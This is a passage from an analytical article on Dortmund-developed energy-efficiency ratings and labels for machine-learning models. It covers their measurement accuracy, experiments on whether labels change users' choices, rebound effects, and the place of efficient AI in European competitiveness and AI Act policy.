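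The later version of the method, from Morik's 2024 paper with Fischer and Thomas Liebig, solves only part of this problem. According to Fischer's dissertation, it now uses the best measured value for each property as the reference, replaces the median with a weighted sum, and lets users set the weights. Quality then always affects the score. With the 2023 weights, however, a program that always gave the same answer would still get the highest score. It would receive all the points for complexity and resource use, which make up two thirds of the total. If every useful model needed at least ten times as much of everything, none could score above 0.4.

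Users can prevent that by giving quality more than half of the weight. Fischer and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2025, without Morik, and found that they liked being able to adjust the weights. The researchers warn that a supplier could also adjust the weights to hide a weakness and make a model look greener than it is.

### How accurate the energy figures are

The Blood Transfusion row in the 2023 results cannot be right. It lists the winning method as using 2.420 Ws in 1.014 milliseconds, an average of almost 2,400 watts, which is far more than an ordinary PC can draw. The energy measurement probably covered a longer period than the time measurement. On MNIST, dividing energy by time gives a plausible 174 watts. Very short runs are hard to measure, and the runs on several of the ten data sets took only a few milliseconds.

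Fischer later checked such software estimates against a plug-in meter in his single-author paper *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025). He put a cheap meter between a workstation and its socket, filmed the display and had a program read the numbers. He ran 30 image networks for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and repeated everything three times.

CodeCarbon, a widely used program that reads the power of the processors at short intervals, gave estimates that were 20–30% too low because it misses parts such as the power supply and the cooling. The simpler ML Emissions Calculator multiplies running time by a fixed power, in this case 300 watts for the graphics processor. Its estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones, which made the workstation draw up to 534 watts.

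These errors matter less for grades than for totals, because the index is a ratio. If CodeCarbon reads 25% too low for both a model and its reference, the error cancels out. If it reads 20% too low for one and 30% too low for the other, the index is off by about 14%. If a fixed power is assumed, errors of +40% for one model and −40% for the other would distort the index by a factor of 2.3 and could easily change a grade.

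Without the graphics processor, nearly all the image networks had errors more than ten times as large. Fischer gives these errors in watt-seconds, so some of the increase may reflect higher energy use per image. Still, the 2023 study ran entirely on an ordinary processor and relied on RAPL, which CodeCarbon also uses, so its energy figures are probably too low. The order of the methods is more reliable, at least where the gaps are large. Errors of this kind would not change the place of a method with an energy index of 12.21, but they might if the index were 1.082.

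### Labels for language models

The Dortmund project "Sustainable LLMs: Energy Efficient Language Models and Transparent Labeling" won an award in November 2025. TU Dortmund's *Sustainability Award of the Department of Computer Science* (2025) names six winners, including Fischer and Buschjäger but not Morik, and praises the labelling of language models as especially innovative. According to the Lamarr Institute, the labels are meant to make AI systems easier to trace. Neither announcement gives figures for the energy saved, so the award is evidence of interest in the idea rather than of its results.

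Language models are harder to label than image networks because the amount of computation varies with the question. In Fischer's measurements, one small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used widely different amounts of energy per answer depending on the prompt. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, tended to raise the models' energy use. A grade therefore means little without a fixed set of questions and settings. Outsiders also need access to the machine to measure its energy use. A plug-in meter works for a model on a workstation but not for one in a data centre, and Fischer writes in his dissertation that, to his knowledge, providers of cloud AI do not publish the exact environmental impact of their services.

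Other groups have built similar tools. *GAISSALabel* (Duran, Castaño and colleagues, 2024) presents a website from Barcelona that draws on the Dortmund index and grades both training and inference from A to E. Users can submit any model, and the site already held labels for 2,007 models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The site uses a weighted average rather than a median, so a very poor result for quality lowers the grade.

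The two labels define efficiency differently, however. The Dortmund rating counts a large number of parameters against a model. GAISSALabel includes the ratio of a model's size to its emissions, which appears to favour the larger of two models with equal emissions. It also counts downloads in a model's favour, on the grounds that reuse spreads the footprint of training. The two tools could thus give the same model different grades even if its energy use were undisputed. According to Klesel and Messer, the industry has no label in common use.

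### Whether labels change people's choices

Two experiments suggest that information about energy has a strong effect, at least in the short term. Klesel and Messer had 365 people choose between a large language model and a small, energy-efficient one. Showing energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. If one person in five would have chosen it without the display, odds 12 times as high would mean three in four. The display also had more influence than people's existing attitudes to the environment. The effect is surprisingly large, given that households typically cut their energy use by only about 2% when they learn how it compares with their neighbours'.

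Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, showed users the answers before telling them about energy use. Users put a question to two unnamed models of different sizes from the same family and picked the better answer. Those who picked the larger model's answer then learned that the other model had used less energy, and could change their vote. On average, 46% did. Over 694 questions, the smaller models' share of wins rose to more than 75%, but this slightly overstates the effect because every tie counts as a win for the smaller model.

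The first round of votes may be more important. Before anyone mentioned energy, large and small models won almost equally often. Some of the set questions asked for a slogan, a recipe and a four-line poem, the kind of routine work for which Morik's criticism of large models is most convincing. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and at least 83% of the questions probably came from students on an online course who had to take part. Arriaga and colleagues also worded the choice to stress the energy saving, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected.

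Klesel and Messer also found that people who had chosen the small model were less satisfied and rated its answers lower, although both options ran the same model. A label could therefore persuade people to try a smaller model but also convince them that it is worse, and some might switch back.

Neither experiment tested an A to E label on people whose choice had consequences for them. A trial in which companies chose models for real work, some with labels and some without, would be far more informative. Fischer and colleagues recommend testing labels in real-world settings next.

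### Hardware and total use

Energy labels leave out the manufacture of the hardware. *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (2024), a review of measurement methods, notes that a full assessment must include the production and disposal of computers. Buschjäger's slides use Apple's figures for the iPhone 14 to show how large the share from production can be. Producing the phone emits about 48 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, and using it emits about 3.7 kilograms a year. Production makes up 79% of the phone's footprint over three years, and it would take about 13 years of use to emit as much as production does.

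Keeping the phone for four years instead of three lowers production emissions from about 16 to 12 kilograms per year. This saving exceeds the annual emissions from the phone's electricity, so a model that let people keep an old phone for another year would reduce emissions more than one that used no energy. A label could reflect this by naming the oldest device on which a model runs acceptably. The 79% figure does not apply to data centres, where processors are used much more heavily than in a phone and electricity probably accounts for a larger share of emissions.

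The labels also cannot show total use. In an article for the Lamarr Institute, Buschjäger calculates the energy that Tesla's driver-assistance chip, which draws about 57 watts, would use if it ran on every car journey in Germany. Germans drove around 630 billion kilometres in 2018, which takes 14 billion hours at an average of 45 kilometres an hour. The chip would therefore use about 0.79 terawatt-hours a year, roughly the output of the country's largest hydroelectric plant. If only one journey in ten used the chip, the total would be 0.08 terawatt-hours. A new chip that needed a fifth of the power would get a much better grade, but if its low consumption led carmakers to install it in every car, the total would double to 0.16 terawatt-hours.

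Economists call this the rebound effect. When each use becomes cheaper, people use more, which cancels some or all of the saving. The extreme case is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that burning coal more efficiently had increased demand for it. For ridge regression on MNIST, the saving would disappear if people classified more than 3.9 times as many digits as before.

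Klesel and Messer looked for one form of rebound, in which people who have made a green choice feel entitled to use more. They found no significant difference in how people prompted the two models. But nobody in the experiment paid less for the small model, whereas a company that can run a model for a quarter of the cost may well add it to products that previously had no AI.

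## Efficiency and European competitiveness

A company that cuts the cost of running its models gains an advantage over its competitors, even if total energy use rises. Some researchers argue that Europe could gain in the same way by specializing in efficient AI. Morik has linked her field to Europe's competitiveness since at least 2020, but she bases the link mainly on trust.

On 29 October 2020, while Germany held the presidency of the Council of the EU, researchers from North Rhine-Westphalia (NRW), the state that includes Dortmund, presented their work to EU representatives at "AI made in NRW", an online event that ML2R, the competence centre led by Morik and Wrobel, helped to organize. According to ML2R (2020), Wrobel moderated and an AI adviser from the European Commission gave the keynote. In her lecture, "Trustworthy machine learning", Morik presented the centre's research on machine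 learning that is trustworthy, meets sustainability standards and makes sense to its users. She also described work on certifying the whole process, from algorithms through the pipelines that turn data into models to the platforms on which they run. The care label of the following year put part of this into practice.

In the closing discussion, the experts together named privacy, trustworthiness, reliability, security and the interaction between users and technology as the basis of strong and competitive European AI. They did not include energy use. The phrase "AI made in Europe" comes from ML2R's own comment that the state's research institutes were paving the way for it. The state co-organized the event to present its research, so it makes sense to treat the remark about competitiveness as a shared hope rather than an economic finding.

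### The meaning of "sustainable" in the brochure

Energy plays a small part in the event's brochure, *Sustainability and Trust for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which Morik wrote with Hammer, van der Aalst and five others. The brochure mostly uses "sustainable" to mean lasting or good for society. It calls for standards that guarantee the quality and sustainability of industrial AI components over the long term, and it describes explanations and safety guarantees as "the fundamental demands of a sustainable AI". The usual German word, *nachhaltig*, is just as broad. Morik uses it in *Status quo der KI-Forschung in Deutschland* when she asks for lasting investment in research and teaching.

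The chapter mentions energy-efficient computing only briefly, in a sentence about researchers in the state who were early to run AI on devices close to where the data arise. Short project descriptions also cover SFB 876, with its "ultra-low power devices", and a laboratory for resource-efficient data analysis. The chapter promotes very large machines too, praising two supercomputers in Jülich as among the most powerful in the world.

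The brochure contains the beginning of an economic argument. Hammer and colleagues cite a forecast that the world market for AI will grow from $27 billion in 2019 to $267 billion in 2027, partly because of the Internet of Things. They see a need for learning algorithms that run on embedded devices, and they introduce Morik as the person who brought hardware considerations into machine learning theory. But suppliers from anywhere can enter a growing market, and the brochure's main reason for expecting local suppliers to do well is the strength of the state's research and industry.

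### Morik's own argument about Europe

Seven months before the event, Morik (2020) argued in *Wie erreichen wir in Deutschland KI-Exzellenz?* ("How do we achieve AI excellence in Germany?") that the challenge in competing with China and the United States was to develop trustworthy, human-centred technology. Such technology could give European AI a distinctive profile and a competitive advantage.

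Morik considers frugal algorithms an urgent need because storing and processing data takes so much energy. Her example is the Dortmund version of Markov random fields for processors that cannot represent real numbers. The approximation has proven guarantees, which she counts as a contribution to trustworthy AI.

A reader can infer from the two paragraphs that frugal methods with guarantees help Europe compete by making AI more trustworthy, but Morik does not draw that conclusion herself. The connection is narrow because the guarantee creates the trust, while frugality only makes the method usable on a small chip. A guarantee also helps a buyer only if it keeps the possible error small, and Morik and her co-authors had found hard cases with large errors.

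Most of the article is about people. She points out that leading locations in the United States and China each have about 20 AI professorships, and that German employers advertised 543 machine learning jobs in February alone. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *How important is German AI research worldwide?*, she says that Europe needs large, coordinated and long-term investment to "survive alongside China and the USA". The American and Chinese professorships come with postdocs and computer infrastructure, so she seems to want more computing power for Europe too. She doesn't discuss American technology companies in either text, or suggest that efficient algorithms would let Europe manage with fewer computers.

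### The Franco-German initiative

Morik also helped build a research network with France. According to *Propositions conjointes sur l’Enseignement supérieur, la Recherche et l’Innovation* (2019), from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, the French and German governments planned a "virtual centre" for AI that would link four French institutes with six German centres. Morik coordinated the German side, and the research institute Inria coordinated the French side.

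Morik and Inria's Bertrand Braunschweig began working together in late 2018 and organized a first meeting of the centres in 2019. They then coordinated the preparation of a joint declaration, which the two countries' research ministers had signed by April 2020. ML2R's *Germany and France sign Joint Declaration of Intent* (2020) lists measures including joint research proposals, student exchanges and guest professorships, but none on energy. Morik's main concern at the time was money, and in ML2R's *Katharina Morik gives keynote speech in Strasbourg* (2020) she asks a Franco-German parliamentary working group for long-term funding guarantees for the centres.

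The first joint funding was a modest €12 million for 21 projects, or about €570,000 each, according to ActuIA, but the cooperation has lasted. Isabelle Herlin had succeeded Braunschweig as French coordinator by June 2022, when the Lamarr Institute held its *Franco-German Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* near Versailles. In 2026 the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Inria agreed to set up a joint centre for secure and trustworthy AI, with offices opening from July, according to DFKI.

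### How efficiency could help Europe compete

Gupta, Hacker and colleagues (2026) make a much more direct economic case in *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy*. The five professors wrote it as advice to the German environment ministry, so it does not state the ministry's own policy.

They start from the premise that German industry mostly uses AI for narrow tasks, such as predicting when a machine will fail, checking product quality or controlling machinery. A model for one such task can be small. In the Lamarr Institute's *AI in Industry*, Morik says that the necessary expertise is generally available and that what matters now is how consistently companies integrate AI into their processes. If she is right, many companies could do more with AI without more computing power.

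Small models also use less energy and run on cheaper hardware, so a company can keep them on its own machines and depend less on foreign suppliers. Morik's research supports the technical part of this argument well, since her group put learning methods on chips that cost very little to run. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite measurements in which reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering) used on average 30 times as much energy as other models.

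Drawing on workshops with over 100 industry representatives, Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom write in their *French-German Executive's Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026) that Europe struggles to match the United States and China in number of graphics processors. Morik makes only a related point, about how well universities there equip their professors.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that sustainability and competitiveness are "mutually reinforcing", because Europe can lead in a kind of AI that needs less of the resources Europe lacks. In DAAD's interview *AI made in Europe*, the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok also recommends specialized, efficient and transparent AI for Europe. Morik supplies much of the engineering behind Gupta and colleagues' conclusion, but does not draw it herself in her 2020 articles or in the abstract of her 2025 chapter.

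Efficient methods may not make Europe more competitive, because competitors can use them too. Suppose a task needs 4 units of computing power, Europe has 1 and an American competitor has 10. If researchers in Dortmund publish a method that needs only a quarter as much, Europe can do the task once and the competitor can do it ten times. Europe catches up only if once is enough. This is probably true of checking welds in a car factory, where more computing power adds little once a model misses almost no defects. In drug discovery, more computing power may keep producing more results, so the competitor would stay ahead.

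Countries outside Europe also have a reason to economize. DAAD's interviewer begins by citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's language model as proof that developers can train powerful models with few resources.

Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current language models was unlikely to produce significantly more powerful ones. This view looks too pessimistic after the mathematical results of 2026, and it is a poor reason for Europe to leave large models to others.

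### Seven gigafactories and a 15% share

The European Commission wants to end the shortage by building more capacity. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe plans to build seven AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

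A target for a share of world computing capacity gets harder to reach as other countries build more. If Europe had 5% today and world capacity doubled by 2030, Europe would have to multiply its own capacity by six. Efficient algorithms would not help Europe reach the target, because the target measures computing capacity and not the useful work done with it.

Europe still has good reasons to build large models. Some tasks need them, as Gupta and colleagues accept, and many small models are derived from large ones. German companies adapt large models for their own purposes. Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom list distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, among the ways to save energy. If Europe trained no large models, many of its efficient small ones would still depend on American or Chinese models.

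The two strategies are therefore compatible, and many people want both. The companies and institutes that joined Fraunhofer's *Call for Action* (2025) asked for computing power and for "frugal and sustainable AI" in the same list of priorities. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, told Lüber (2025) that he welcomed Europe's willingness to invest massively, but that large models still used far too much electricity. Gupta and colleagues support new data centres in Europe if they meet high environmental standards.

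But the strategies do compete for money and electricity. According to Morik, the German government first planned to spend about €64 million on its five new machine learning centres from 2019 to 2022. Each gigafactory would cost about €4.3 billion, roughly 67 times as much. Electricity is already in short supply in some places. Data centres used nearly 30% of Frankfurt's electricity in 2022, and Gupta and colleagues cite a forecast that data-centre capacity in Germany will grow by about 75% by 2030.

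The gigafactories serve both strategies if they train large models that companies then shrink for their own use. The strategies conflict more if the gigafactories waste energy running large models for jobs that small ones could do. Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom concede that "the business case is not clear" for scaling up Europe's infrastructure, and advise identifying the important uses first. The envoy's proposal to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics partly does this.

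### What the AI Act requires

Efficiency can attract customers only if they can compare how much energy models use, and the EU's AI Act does little to help them so far. Under Article 53, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. Such estimates can be far off, as the Dortmund measurements of MobileNetV3 showed.

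The Commission has also requested technical standards for reducing the energy use of high-risk AI systems over their lifetime and for developing general-purpose models efficiently. In July 2026 these standards were still missing, so providers lacked detailed rules for documenting energy use. Article 95 also encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover energy-efficient programming and training.

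A public label would require much more, because buyers would have to see the figures, which would have to come from the same task under the same conditions. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a duty to document energy use but no duty to publish it. In April 2026, Gupta and colleagues wrote that no leading proprietary model had a disclosed figure for energy use per query. They want the law to require standardized, public and independently audited figures that include inference.

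Article 53 also does not cover the models on which the economic argument depends. A small company's quality-control model is not a general-purpose model, so under that article the company does not have to document the model's energy use, and it has no official figure to show customers. A voluntary label could fill the gap, and Fraunhofer's appeal names a "label for sustainable AI" as a possible joint project.

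Gupta and colleagues would go further and make AI platforms offer users, by default, the most energy-efficient model that can handle the required type of content, such as text or images, with advanced reasoning switched off. Like the early Dortmund energy ratings, the proposal is flawed because it sets no minimum quality. Users who got a poor answer might ask again and lose some of the energy saved. But if a reasoning model uses 30 times as much energy, they would have to ask about 30 times to lose all of the saving, so the default would probably still save energy on routine questions.
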